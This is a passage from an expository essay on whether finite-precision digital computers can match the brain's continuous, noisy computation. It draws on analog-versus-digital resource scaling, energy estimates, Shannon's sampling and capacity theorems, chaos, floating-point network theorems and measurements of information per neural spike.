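The electrons in a current arrive at random moments, so averaging over n arrivals leaves a relative error of about 1/√n. Each extra bit of precision doubles the number of levels, so the error has to halve. That takes four times as many electrons, and eight more bits take 4⁸, or 65,536, times as many. The patent gives almost the same figure for the extra power or area that an analog circuit needs to go from 8-bit to 16-bit addition. A digital circuit needs only twice as much, because each extra bit adds one more copy of the same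 small circuit.

As precision increases, the resources digital circuits need grow faster for multiplication, but still far more slowly than those analog circuits need. Chatterjee, Panda and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Inherent Error-Resiliency of Neuromorphic Computing to achieve Extreme Energy-Efficiency*, count 234 transistors in a 3-bit digital circuit that multiplies and adds, and 2,544 in an 8-bit version. The five extra bits require about 11 times as many transistors, while the analog rule gives a factor of 1,024 for the same increase in precision.

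Analog circuits use fewer resources than digital ones at low precision, but their resource use grows faster as precision increases, so the two must be equal at some precision. The table assumes this happens at 8 bits and sets the resource use there to 1. The last column splits the number among several 4-bit analog units and leaves out the resources needed to coordinate them.

| Precision of the sum | One analog circuit | Digital circuit | Several 4-bit analog units |
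|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| 8 bits | 1 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 12 bits | 256 | 1.5 | 0.012 |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 2 | 0.016 |

The last column shows why Sarpeshkar favours a hybrid. Each unit works at a precision where analog is efficient, and higher precision requires only more units. In one version of the patented design, each unit stores its part of the number as electric charge. When the charge reaches a threshold, the unit resets to zero and sends a pulse to its neighbour, like carrying a one in addition. At intervals, another circuit moves each value back to the nearest of a fixed set of levels, which removes noise before it builds up. Sarpeshkar reports in *Analog synthetic biology* (2014) that an experimental chip performed 16-bit addition with four interacting 4-bit units.

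The precision at which digital computation starts to do better than analog depends on the task and the device. Chatterjee and colleagues cite the 1998 paper as showing that analog circuits have the advantage below 8 bits and that digital circuits do better when the signal-to-noise ratio must exceed 60 decibels, which is a little under 10 bits by their conversion formula. In the 2014 paper, Sarpeshkar calculates the power and the number of molecules needed for addition inside a yeast cell, with protein molecules as the signals. Digital addition starts to need less power near 10 bits and fewer molecules near 8 bits, but the power figure drops to about 7 bits if the digital design can represent a 1 with a tenth as many molecules. A 10-bit sum would take almost the cell's entire power budget with either method.

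Coordination can also use up much of the saving. *Analog vs. Digital Spatial Transforms* (2020) compares circuits for a common step in signal processing and finds that the digital version is more energy-efficient at precisions of 30 decibels (a little under 5 bits) and above. The analog circuits took up much less space on the chip, but the converters that put their output into digital form cancelled that advantage.

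Sarpeshkar thinks the brain probably computes in a hybrid way, and that this is an important and overlooked reason it can run on 12 watts. If so, the brain is efficient partly because each of its signals carries few bits. That supports Chirimuuta's claim that evolution economised. But it counts against the view that brains learn well because they keep digits that computers discard, since the hybrid design also discards digits every time it moves a value to the nearest level.

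### How large the energy gap is

Chirimuuta quotes an estimate that the brain runs on about 17 watts and a large computing cluster on about 2 megawatts, roughly 120,000 times as much. At those rates, the cluster uses as much energy in an hour and a half as a brain does in twenty years.

But a cluster can do many jobs at once, so its total power use overstates the gap for any one job. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Brain Efficiency* imagines an AI system that draws a megawatt and runs a thousand copies of an agent. Each copy would use a kilowatt, which the commenter puts at 100 times the power of a brain but only 10 times that of a whole human body.

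Comparisons by energy per operation are much less certain, because they depend on what counts as an operation in a brain. According to HuffPost's *Dare to Be 100*, Sarpeshkar's 1998 paper put the brain at 3.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 12 watts, that is about 3.3 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule). Sarpeshkar (2012), in *Ultra Low-Power Biomedical and Bio-Inspired Systems*, gives about 0.2 femtojoules. NIST's *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices* gives the brain's rate as 10¹⁸ operations a second on 20 watts, or 0.02 femtojoules per operation. The highest energy figure is more than 150 times the lowest, almost entirely because the counts of operations differ.

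The energy gap between computers and brains is much wider when a computer simulates a brain than when it only has to match what the brain can do. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a simulation of 2.5 million mouse neurons on a personal computer that drew 400 watts and ran 9,000 times slower than real time. The mouse's brain draws 10 milliwatts, so the computer used about 360 million times as much energy for each second of brain activity. Such figures support Chirimuuta's doubts about copying the brain in detail, but they are little evidence of how much energy a machine would need to learn the same skills in another way.

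### Milinkovic and Aru's biological computationalism

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru reach a similar position from the study of consciousness. They call it biological computationalism, and Milinkovic sets it out in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*. They attribute three properties to the brain's way of computing:

- It is hybrid. Spikes and releases of neurotransmitter are discrete events, but they depend on continuously changing voltages and chemical concentrations, and alter them in turn.
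- It is "scale-inseparable", meaning that no clean line divides the algorithm from the cells that carry it out. Changing an ion channel or a dendrite changes the computation.
- It is "metabolically grounded". Limited energy shapes what the brain can represent, how it learns and which patterns of activity are stable.

Milinkovic and Aru think a synthetic system might have a mind if its physical organisation had the same three properties. They also accept that digital systems can become more capable, and doubt only that this would make them mind-like. Their position is therefore compatible with a computer that learns anything a person can, from as few examples.

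The blog post *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025) agrees that the brain is hybrid and scale-inseparable but denies that these ideas are new. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman had long stressed that the brain is both hardware and software. The post also suggests that the brain's energy limits may be incidental to consciousness, since an AI system could have different limits, or almost none, with no obvious difference.

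The blog SelfAwarePatterns disputes how much follows from the first two properties. Converting a continuous signal to digits loses some information, but a brain's responses also vary from one occasion to the next, so the loss doesn't matter if it is smaller than that variation. Engineers divided computers into layers, such as software and hardware, so that people could understand and maintain them. The brain evolved without anyone needing to understand it, so its lack of layers doesn't show that layers would stop it working. Loading a program also changes the physical state of a computer's memory. A reader of the blog answers that those changes are easy to undo, whereas a brain permanently alters its own hardware in normal use. That is a real difference, but a computer can keep a permanent record of what it has learned by not erasing it.

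SelfAwarePatterns does accept that doing in software what hardware could do directly takes more power and time. Whether that affects the number of examples a machine needs is a separate question.

### From joules to examples

The energy a machine uses in training is the product of three quantities:

energy = examples × operations per example × joules per operation

The brain's energy efficiency concerns the last of these, which can change without affecting the others. In the earlier mushroom-sorting example, one learner needed 20 photographs and the other 2,000. If the slower learner is a program, moving it to a chip that uses a thousandth of the energy will not reduce the number of photographs it needs.

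Energy could indirectly affect how many examples a learner needs, if learning from fewer examples took much more computation on each. Suppose one method learns the mushrooms from 20 photographs but needs a billion operations for each, or 20 billion in total, while another needs 2,000 photographs but only a thousand operations for each, or 2 million in total. A machine with only enough energy for a billion operations would have to use the second method and collect more photographs. A brain could use the first method if its chemistry did the extra work with almost no additional energy.

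The chemistry that matters may be in plasticity, the changes in neurons and synapses that underlie learning. Chirimuuta notes that the pace and course of plasticity depend on chemical processes that artificial networks leave out, and finds it unsurprising that these networks learn at very different rates from animals. One such process is the calcium signaling that determines whether a synapse strengthens or weakens. Others might record how often a synapse has changed, so that a single experience could have a large effect where it was useful and leave older knowledge intact. If a computer could reproduce this only by simulating the molecules, the amount of computation required would be one reason computers need more examples than animals do.

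This is the best case for a link, but it is still a conjecture. Artificial networks also differ from animals in their wiring, built-in knowledge and kind of experience, and any of these could explain a difference in learning. To test the chemistry alone, researchers would have to add it to a network, keep everything else the same, and count the examples the network then needed. If it needed fewer, they would also have to check whether a short formula worked as well as the full chemistry. Simulating ten chemical concentrations at a synapse would take ten stored numbers instead of one. Across a whole brain, that would take much more memory and computation, but far less than simulating every molecule.

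Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much of this detail affects what the brain does, and cites a 2018 study by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues in which an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. The study examined how the circuit responds to what an animal sees, so it is weaker evidence about plasticity, where the chemistry may matter more.

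Chirimuuta replies more broadly that no sharp boundary separates the brain's thinking from its metabolism, so nobody can assume in advance that a given molecule is irrelevant. That is a fair warning, but some things affect thinking without contributing to it. Low blood sugar, for example, makes it harder to concentrate, and the designer of a learning machine has no reason to copy that effect.

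## The view that enough bits can stand in for any continuous signal

Many people who think a computer can match the brain accept that neural signals are continuous, but reply that a computer can copy such a signal so closely that nothing in the brain could respond to the difference. Turing (1950) gave an early version of this reply. He agreed that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, and that a small error in the size of one nerve impulse may make a large difference to the next. He compared the nervous system to a differential analyser, an analog machine for solving differential equations. A digital computer couldn't predict exactly what such a machine would type, but it could give the right sort of answer. If asked for the value of π, the computer might choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. An interrogator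 who saw only the typed answers would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

Turing didn't work out how many digits are enough, but most of the mathematics for doing so already existed. Shannon (1949) had developed it in *Communication in the Presence of Noise* for telephone and television signals, and it applies to any quantity that varies over time, including a neuron's voltage.

### Samples in place of a curve

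A computer can store a curve only as a list of values at separate moments, so it might seem bound to miss whatever happens in between. The sampling theorem gives a condition under which it misses nothing. If a signal contains no frequencies above W cycles per second, its values at moments 1/(2W) seconds apart determine it completely. Shannon's intuitive reason is that such a signal can't change to a substantially new value in less than half a cycle of its highest frequency. The whole curve can be rebuilt from the samples x_n with this formula:

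```
x(t) = Σ_n  x_n · sin(π(2Wt − n)) / (π(2Wt − n))
```

Each term is a pulse that equals x_n at its own sampling moment and zero at all the others, so the sum passes through every sample. Only one curve with no frequencies above W passes through them all. Mathematicians had proved the theorem before Shannon, but according to *The Origins of the Sampling Theorem* (1999), it became common knowledge among communication engineers only after his papers.

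If a signal doesn't meet the condition, its samples can be identical to those of a different signal. For example, if a computer takes 1,000 samples a second, a wave of 900 cycles per second gives exactly the same samples as a wave of 100, and measuring each sample more precisely won't tell them apart. Strictly, no signal that starts and stops can meet the condition, as Shannon acknowledged. Real signals only come close to meeting it, with so little power above some frequency that leaving that power out causes a negligible error.

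A neuron's voltage has almost no content above a certain frequency, because the membrane takes time to charge and smooths out very fast changes. If 10,000 cycles per second is a high enough limit, the computer needs 20,000 samples a second, or 40 to 80 for a spike lasting 2 to 4 milliseconds. These samples are a twentieth of a millisecond apart, but they also determine the curve between them, so they can locate a spike's peak much more finely than that gap.

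### How many bits each sample needs

The samples are still real numbers, so the computer has to round them. With b bits it can divide a range R into 2^b steps, each of size R/2^b. Rounding each sample to the middle of its step makes an error of at most half a step.

Tee and Taylor give a neuron's voltage range as −70 to +40 millivolts, which is 110 millivolts wide. With 8 bits, the steps are about 0.43 millivolts and the rounding error is at most about 0.21 millivolts. With 16 bits, the steps are about 1.7 microvolts (millionths of a volt) and the error is at most about 0.84 microvolts.

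To keep the error below some value e, the computer needs log₂(R/2e) bits, rounded up, where R is the signal's range. Each extra bit halves the error, so even very high accuracy takes few bits. Keeping the error below a billionth of a volt takes 26 bits, and ten more bits keep it below a trillionth.

No finite number of bits brings the error to zero. Shannon made the same point about messages. Specifying one continuous quantity exactly would take infinitely many binary digits, but people can always tolerate some discrepancy, and once they fix a tolerance, the number of digits is finite. In telephony, the tolerance depends on the listener. Listeners don't notice some changes in the timing of a sound's component waves, so an engineer needn't preserve that timing exactly. In a brain, the tolerance depends on what other neurons can respond to. Anyone who believes that every digit of a voltage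 matters will reject any tolerance, and the reply to that objection relies on noise.

### How much information survives noise

Without noise, the digits of a single voltage could encode the text of an entire library, just as one weight in Siegelmann and Sontag's network encodes an infinite table of answers. Noise prevents this by scrambling the later digits.

Shannon's capacity theorem gives the limit. For a signal with average power S, and Gaussian noise of average power N that is independent from one sample to the next, the most information a sample can carry is

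```
C = ½ log₂(1 + S/N)  bits
```

The formula reflects how many values a receiver can distinguish. Received values spread over a range proportional to √(S + N), and noise blurs each of them over a range proportional to √N, so the receiver can distinguish roughly √(1 + S/N) values. If S/N is 100, that is about 10 values, or 3.3 bits. With long enough codes, a sender can get arbitrarily close to the rate the formula gives with arbitrarily few errors, but no code can reliably exceed it.

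A computer loses little by rounding such a signal. Rounding with a step of size d adds an error with an average power of about d²/12. Adding this error to the noise already in the signal gives the figures below, again for a ratio of 100. Step sizes are multiples of the original noise's typical size (its standard deviation).

| Step size | Bits of information per sample |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.73 |
| 2 | 3.12 |
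| 1 | 3.27 |
| 1/2 | 3.31 |
| 1/4 | 3.33 |
| No rounding | 3.33 |

Once the step is as small as the noise, all the remaining digits together add about 0.06 bits of information about the signal. Those digits may be different every time, but they record almost entirely noise. The computer has to store more than 3.3 bits per sample, because covering nearly all the values that occur in steps the size of the noise takes about 80 levels, or 7 bits. Roughly half of that storage holds noise.

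A difference smaller than the noise can still matter. Shannon pointed out that a receiver can reliably detect a very small difference by combining many samples, if the difference lasts long enough. A brain could do this by averaging over time or over many neurons. Rounding doesn't have to prevent a computer from doing the same. Suppose the true value is 0.3 of a step above one of the computer's levels. Without noise, the computer rounds it to that level every time, and averaging can't recover the 0.3. With noise about as large as a step, some readings land on higher levels and some on lower ones, and their average settles close to 0.3, so the noise that limits the brain also makes the computer's rounding less harmful.

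The formula assumes Gaussian noise, which Shannon proved reduces capacity the most for a given noise power. A signal with some other noise might therefore carry more information. But its capacity would be unlimited only if the noise left some differences between signal values perfectly intact. Noise that always added either exactly 0 or exactly 1 millivolt would do that, because it wouldn't change the digits after the decimal point of the voltage in millivolts. Nobody has proposed a source of such noise in a cell.

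### How errors grow through many steps

So far the computer has only copied a signal. To learn or think, it has to process one through many steps, and each step passes on the errors of the steps before. Suppose each step multiplies any existing error by at most K and adds a new rounding error of at most δ. After T steps, the error is at most

```
δ × (1 + K + K² + … + K^(T−1))
```

The number of extra bits needed to bring this back down to δ depends mostly on whether K is less than, equal to or greater than 1.

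| K | Extra bits for 1,000 steps | Extra bits for a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 141 | about 137,500 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If errors shrink at each step, one or a few extra bits are enough for a computation of any length. If errors only add up, the number of extra bits grows as the logarithm of the number of steps. The last two rows require the most bits because they follow the same rule that limits Siegelmann and Sontag's network, with log₂K more bits for each step.

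A neuron below its threshold belongs in the first row, because its voltage drifts back towards its resting value and the effects of old errors fade. If a deviation shrinks by 63% in 20 milliseconds, and the computer updates the voltage 20,000 times a second, K is about 0.9975. The accumulated error then never exceeds about 400 times a single rounding error, and nine extra bits are enough to cancel it however long the simulation runs, though the threshold itself is a harder case.

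These bounds assume that a programmer knows K. A badly arranged calculation can lose all accuracy in three operations. *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example (1/δ) × (1 + δ − 1), which equals 1 for any δ except zero. If δ is 2^−30, a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds 1 + δ to 1, then subtracts 1 and returns 0, an error of 100%. It would return exactly 1 with 64-bit numbers, or with 32-bit numbers if it subtracted 1 from 1 before adding δ.

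### What networks of rounded numbers can represent

Rounding can cause such errors at many points in an artificial network, so it isn't obvious that the network can still do everything it could do without rounding. By the classical universal approximation theorem, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, but the theorem assumes exact real numbers.

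Park and colleagues proved a version for networks in which the inputs, the weights and every intermediate result are floating-point numbers. They considered two kinds of unit: one that outputs 1 or 0 depending on whether its input reaches a threshold, and the widely used ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For any continuous target function f* and any ε above zero, some such network f satisfies

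```
|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ |f*(x) − round(f*(x))| + ε
```

for every floating-point input x between 0 and 1. The first term on the right is the error from rounding the correct answer, which no machine with that number format could avoid. So the network can be as good as the format allows, give or take ε. It also needs only about as many weights as the classical theorem requires, up to a constant factor. The result covers the standard 16-, 32- and 64-bit formats.

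Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) removed even the error tolerance ε in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*. For any function on inputs between −1 and 1, continuous or not, some floating-point network gives exactly the correctly rounded value. This is possible because there are only finitely many floating-point inputs to get right. With ReLU units, the result holds even in two 8-bit formats. It also holds for units that pass on their input unchanged. With exact arithmetic, a network of those units could compute only straight-line functions, but rounding errors put small bends in the line, and the proof builds all the other functions from those bends.

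The order in which a chip adds numbers can change the rounded total, and chips often compute a unit's response slightly wrong. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) allowed for both in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* and found that four layers of the usual kinds of unit can still represent every function. An exception is a network whose units compute a cosine, because the cosine is so flat near zero that any first layer gives the same output for 0 and the smallest positive number.

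These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them. The networks can also be enormous. There are about 2.1 billion 32-bit numbers between −1 and 1, so a function of two inputs has about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ input pairs. If the function gives an arbitrary yes or no for each pair, the weights must hold as much information as a table of all the answers, about 570 petabytes. A network can be small only if the function has some regularity.

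### Chaotic systems

Chaos is the best-known difficulty for the digital view. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so it belongs in the resource-intensive rows of the table above. Landgrebe and Smith argue that consciousness depends on chaotic interaction between brain, body and environment. They add that engineers design digital computers to suppress such effects, and that these computers can at best approximate them. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) summarise the argument in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, a survey of objections to machine consciousness that takes no side.

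If a computer keeps p decimal digits, its error after time T is roughly 10^−p × e^(ΛT), where Λ (the Lyapunov exponent) is the rate at which neighbouring paths separate. *Transient fractality as a mechanism for emergent irreversibility in chaotic Hamiltonian dynamics* (2018) applies this to a simulated ball bouncing inside a fixed boundary (a billiard), with Λ = 0.46. With 16 digits and a tolerance of 0.01, the simulation is reliable up to a time of about 70. Each extra bit extends this by ln 2/Λ, or about 1.5 units of time. Doubling the number of digits gives a little more than twice the reliable time, but that time is finite for any fixed number of digits.

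Simulations of the Lorenz equations, a simplified three-variable model of the weather, follow the same pattern. *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaos of Lorenz equation* (2013) reports a comparison of 29 standard methods of solving them. The solutions agreed up to a time of about 16.9 in 32-bit arithmetic and 35.4 in 64-bit. The 64-bit format has 29 more bits of precision, so each extra bit added about 0.64 units of time. *Quantifying the computability of the Lorenz system* (2013) reports a gain of about 2.5 units per decimal digit, or 0.75 per bit, and a simulation that reached a time of about 1,000 using 420 digits.

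So a computer can't follow the exact path of a chaotic brain for long, but the brain couldn't repeat that path either if it started again from the same state. Suppose a brain circuit were as chaotic as the Lorenz equations and noise disturbed it by one part in a thousand. By the rule of 2.5 units of time for each digit, two runs from the same start would separate after about 7.5 units. A 64-bit simulation could follow a noiseless version of the circuit for about 35 units, so noise would make the circuit's path unrepeatable while rounding errors were still tiny. If a child would still have learned to talk with a slightly different pattern of noise, then learning to talk doesn't depend on following one exact path. A simulation needs to have the right range of possible paths, with the right probabilities, which is the kind of match Turing described.

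Finite precision can spoil the probabilities too. For example, the doubling map doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.1, it gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and so on for ever. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each step uses up one stored digit. The 32-bit version of 0.1 has its last 1 in the 27th binary place, so after 27 steps the computer reaches exactly 0 and stays there. More bits only postpone this. *When Chaos Meets Computers* shows that the doubling map and the similar tent map never display their true long-run behaviour on a digital computer, even at high precision, but adds that the result doesn't directly carry over to most chaotic systems.

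Digital simulations of other systems fail less severely. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so any simulated path must eventually return to an earlier value and then repeat. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) demonstrates this with the Gauss map, which takes the fractional part of 1/x. In an 8-bit format there are only 49 numbers from 0 to 1, few enough to draw every possible path. The longest cycle grows with the square root of the number of values the format can represent, so two more bits roughly double it. Cycles in 64-bit arithmetic can therefore be very long, but researchers don't fully understand why simulations so often give the right long-run averages even though they must eventually repeat.

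When the system being copied is itself noisy, the computer can easily avoid running out of digits by adding a random binary digit to the end of the number after each doubling. The results then have the same statistics as the doubling map started from a random number. A physical device that doubled a voltage would also get its new digits from noise.

### Thresholds and jumps

A function that jumps is hard to approximate for a different reason. Near the jump, two inputs that differ by less than any rounding error can have very different outputs. Hwang and colleagues' theorem covers functions with jumps, but only for inputs that are already floating-point numbers. If the true input lies between two of those, rounding may move it to the other side of the jump. No program that reads a number's digits one at a time can always determine whether the number is exactly 0.5, because after it has read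 0.5000, a later digit could still be nonzero.

The spike threshold is close to being such a jump. More bits shrink the range of voltages in which the problem occurs, but can't eliminate it. Suppose that each time a neuron might fire, its voltage is equally likely to be anywhere in a 10-millivolt range around the threshold. With 16 bits, rounding can change whether the neuron fires only if the voltage is within 0.84 microvolts of the threshold, which happens at most about once in 6,000 times. With 26 bits, it happens at most about once in 6 million.

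Near its threshold, the neuron itself doesn't always respond the same way to the same input. If noise typically shifted its voltage by 0.1 millivolts, its response would be uncertain whenever the voltage was within about 0.1 millivolts of the threshold, which is 2% of the time. In that range, the neuron's probability of firing changes smoothly with the voltage, so a simulation that includes the noise has a continuous function to copy.

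### Whether numerical methods can solve any differential equation

Campero and colleagues raise a more general doubt when they discuss the objection that consciousness needs analog processing. They grant that a neural network can approximate any continuous function, but write that no known numerical method, including a digital neural network, can approximate the solutions of an arbitrary set of differential equations to arbitrary precision. Physiologists describe neurons with differential equations, so this would be a serious problem if it applied to those equations.

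For a large class of equations, a computer that works in discrete steps can approximate the continuous solution as closely as needed by making the steps smaller. The simplest numerical method, Euler's, follows the current slope for a short time, works out the new slope, and repeats. For the equation y′ = y, starting at 1, the true value at time 1 is e, or about 2.7183. Euler's method gives 2.5937 with ten steps, 2.7048 with a hundred and 2.7169 with a thousand. Each tenfold increase in steps cuts the error about tenfold.

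A standard theorem guarantees this whenever the equation's slope changes by at most L times any change in y, for some fixed L. If the solution's second derivative never exceeds M and each step adds a rounding error of at most δ, the total error at time T is at most

```
(hM/2 + δ/h) × (e^(LT) − 1) / L
```

Doubling the number of steps and adding two bits halves this bound, so a computer can make the error arbitrarily small. The exponential factor in the bound is also why chaotic systems take so much computation to simulate accurately. The standard equations for a neuron's voltage, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, satisfy the condition over the range of voltages a neuron can have.

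The claim is right if "arbitrary" includes equations that break the condition. Take y′ = √y, starting at 0. One solution stays at 0 forever, and another is y = t²/4. Euler's method will find only the first, since the slope at 0 is 0. But the equation doesn't determine which solution is right, so an analog machine wouldn't solve it any better. Its noise would determine which solution it followed.

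Campero and colleagues also cite Pour-El and Richards as having found equations that analog computers can solve and discrete systems can't. Pour-El and Richards proved that no program can compute the wave they describe, but they didn't prove that anyone could prepare it in a physical device. Campero and colleagues themselves say it remains to be seen whether brains compute anything that digital computers can't. Without some evidence that they do, the existence of equations that digital computers can't solve is no reason to think that the brain's equations are among them.

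### Cost, and knowing what to copy

The argument from bits refutes the claim that rounding alone prevents a computer from doing what a noisy, continuous brain does, but it doesn't show that building such a computer is practical. Recording one voltage at 20,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample produces 40 kilobytes a second. Recording one voltage for each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would produce about 3.4 petabytes a second, before any calculation. A realistic model would need many voltages for each neuron, as well as the chemical concentrations that concern Chirimuuta. The storage and computation required would depend mostly on the number of quantities and time steps, and extra bits per number would add relatively little.

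The number of digits a simulation needs can depend heavily on the method of calculation. *On the numerical simulation of propagation of micro-level inherent uncertainty* (2011) cites an estimate that solving the Lorenz equations reliably up to a time of 1,000 with the common fourth-order Runge–Kutta method would require 10,000-digit numbers, time steps of 10^−170 and about 3 × 10^160 years of computing. Two years later, *Quantifying the computability of the Lorenz system* reached about the same time with 420-digit numbers, using a different method. An enormous estimate for simulating a brain might likewise reflect the chosen method, though there is no guarantee that anyone will find a better one.

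The other gap is that every theorem here is about how well a computer can copy a signal, function or equation that is already known. Nobody can write down the function that turns a child's experience into the ability to speak. Turing suggested avoiding this problem by writing a program that simulates a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it. As a first approximation, he assumed that this would take about as much work as educating a human child. The mathematics of bits doesn't support that assumption. A computer could represent an adult's mind to any accuracy and still need far more examples than a child to learn what that adult knows.

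## How much precision neurons and synapses carry

The number of bits a digital copy of a brain needs depends on how finely neurons can distinguish one signal from another. Physiologists have measured this for the timing of spikes and the sizes of synapses, and usually find a few bits in both cases.

### The most a spike could carry

One neuron's spikes look much alike, so most of the information they carry is in their timing. To put a limit on it, divide time into short bins and write 1 for a bin with a spike and 0 for a bin without one. Donald MacKay and Warren McCulloch analysed spike trains this way in 1952. If a neuron fires r times a second on average and each bin lasts Δt seconds, the most information a spike can carry is about

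```
log₂( e / (r × Δt) )  bits
```

where e is about 2.718. The approximation works when most bins are empty. Eliasmith takes the formula from *Spikes* (1997), a book by Fred Rieke and colleagues, and applies it to a rate of 10 spikes a second, the average for pyramidal cells, the most common neurons in the cortex.

At that rate there are 100 one-millisecond bins for every spike. Picking one bin out of 100 takes 6.6 bits. The e adds another 1.4 bits because spikes can bunch together and leave long gaps instead of coming once every 100 bins. The total is 8.1 bits, compared with 5.8 for 5-millisecond bins and 14.7 for 10-microsecond bins. Halving the bin width adds one bit, so if every digit of a spike's timing mattered, a single spike could carry unlimited information.

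A receiver that only counted spikes and ignored their timing would get much less information. *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience* (2013) covers both timing codes and count codes. For a neuron that averages 10 spikes a second, the count over one second can carry at most 4.8 bits, or about half a bit per spike.

### What recordings show

Experimenters measure how much of this capacity a neuron uses by showing an animal the same thing many times. Any change in the neuron's spikes from one repeat to the next is noise. They subtract this noise from the total variability of the spike train, both measured in bits, and the difference is the information the spikes carry about what the animal saw.

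In *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, Strong, Koberle and colleagues measured how much information is carried by the spikes of H1, a neuron in the fly's visual system that responds to horizontal motion. A fly that couldn't move watched vertical stripes drift left and right at random. With 3-millisecond bins, the spike train had a variability of 157 bits a second, about half of which was noise. The remaining 78 bits a second were information, which works out to 1.8 bits per spike. The formula allows about 4.5 at H1's firing rate of roughly 40 spikes a second. About half the variability was information at every bin size from 800 milliseconds down to 2, so finer timing kept adding information. In a small set of recordings from monkey visual cortex, Strong and colleagues found about 2 bits per spike with 5-millisecond bins.

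Rieke and colleagues found somewhat higher values. According to Eliasmith, the neurons they studied coded most efficiently with bins of 0.4 milliseconds, at about 3 bits per spike, and less efficiently with shorter bins. Eliasmith also gives a wider range of 3 to 7 bits per spike, or about 300 bits a second. A neuron carrying 300 bits a second at 3 bits per spike fires 100 times a second, and at that rate the ceiling with 0.4-millisecond bins is about 6 bits per spike. The highest efficiency Eliasmith cites comes from *Naturalistic stimuli increase the rate and efficiency of information transmission* (1995), by Rieke and two co-authors, which found that neurons in the frog's auditory system reached 90% of the ceiling when the frogs heard natural sounds.

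Spike timing in the fly is also more precise under natural conditions. In *Neural Coding of Natural Stimuli*, Nemenman, Lewen and colleagues (2008) took flies outdoors and rotated them along paths modelled on real flights while recording from H1. After a change of direction, the time of each spike varied between repeats by 0.7 to 1.2 milliseconds. The gap between the first two spikes varied by only 0.2 milliseconds, because the two tended to come early or late together. Measuring spike times in bins of half a millisecond or less, instead of 2 milliseconds, revealed nearly 30% more information. That is almost one extra bit in the roughly 30 milliseconds a fly takes to react, enough to distinguish nearly twice as many motions.

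Spavieri, Eichner and Borst (2010), in *Coding Efficiency of Fly Motion Processing Is Set by Firing Rate*, recorded from the same neuron at many temperatures and light levels. The amount of information it carried depended mainly on its firing rate and much less on how precisely its spikes were timed. Both results can be true because fine timing can add information in any one condition while firing rate accounts for most of the difference between conditions.

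H1 may also be unusually precise. *Spike timing and the coding of naturalistic sounds*, a study of songbirds, notes that the clearest evidence for precise timing came from invertebrates and from the sense organs and thalamus of vertebrates, where the thalamus relays sensory signals. The evidence was much less clear for central areas of the vertebrate brain, which matter more for human learning.

### Where the noise comes from

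The axon adds very little noise. Eliasmith cites a 1975 measurement by Lass and Abeles, who found that 10 centimetres of insulated axon varies a spike's arrival time by only a few microseconds. If that were the only noise, each spike from a neuron firing 10 times a second could carry about 15 bits.

Synapses are much less reliable than axons. Many spikes release no transmitter at all, and the amount in each packet varies. Suppose a synapse responds to one spike in five, at random, and has no other faults. If the axon fires 10 spikes a second and their timing is measured in 1-millisecond bins, the synapse can pass on at most about 1.4 of each spike's 8.1 bits. The receiving cell can recover some of the lost information if the same axon makes several synapses on it.

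### Eliasmith's case that the brain is discrete

Eliasmith concludes from the measurements of spikes that the brain is discrete in time, with a step of about 1 millisecond. Eliasmith calls a system discrete relative to a time step if its state stays constant through each step, apart from brief transitions. Neurons are noisy but still respond similarly to similar signals, so their code can't depend on exact spike times. Eliasmith adds that the brain is also discrete in state, because a neuron either fires or doesn't. If the brain is discrete in both ways, another machine that could transmit information at a similar rate should be able to process information as the brain does.

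The outdoor fly recordings suggest that a 1-millisecond step is too coarse for at least one neuron. Recording spikes to the nearest tenth of a millisecond would fix this with only 3.3 more bits per spike.

A better objection is that limited precision is different from discreteness. Noise makes it hard to tell a spike at 10.4 milliseconds from one at 10.6, but it doesn't sort spikes into the fixed time slots that Piccinini thinks a digital code would need. Eliasmith makes the narrower claim, in *Discreteness and Relevance*, a reply to the neuroscientist Roman Poznanski, that the process in the brain may be continuous but a complete description of it can be discrete. The same is true of the voltages in a computer. This claim is better supported, and it is all that a digital imitation of the brain requires.

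The estimate still assumes that all the information relevant to thinking passes through the timing of spikes. In 2000, Eliasmith wrote that small differences in a spike's shape didn't seem to affect the release of transmitter, but the experiments that Zbili and Debanne review found that they do. A spike can therefore carry a graded signal along with its timing. Eliasmith also argues that noise would limit the precision of any voltage code. He is probably right, but a figure for spike timing alone may still be too low because it leaves out the graded signal.

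### Graded signals and one very complicated neuron

Tee and Taylor note that neurons in the first stages of hearing communicate with graded voltages. Neurons in the outer retina do too. A graded voltage can affect another cell through a chemical synapse only by controlling the release of whole packets of transmitter.

Suppose a graded synapse can release up to about 100 packets in some period, each independently and at random. If it releases n on average, the number varies with a standard deviation of about √n. About 10 levels fit between 0 and 100 packets if spaced two standard deviations apart, which gives 3.3 bits. Each additional bit requires four times as many packets. A graded synapse could therefore carry more than a spiking one if it released packets fast enough, but its precision would still be finite.

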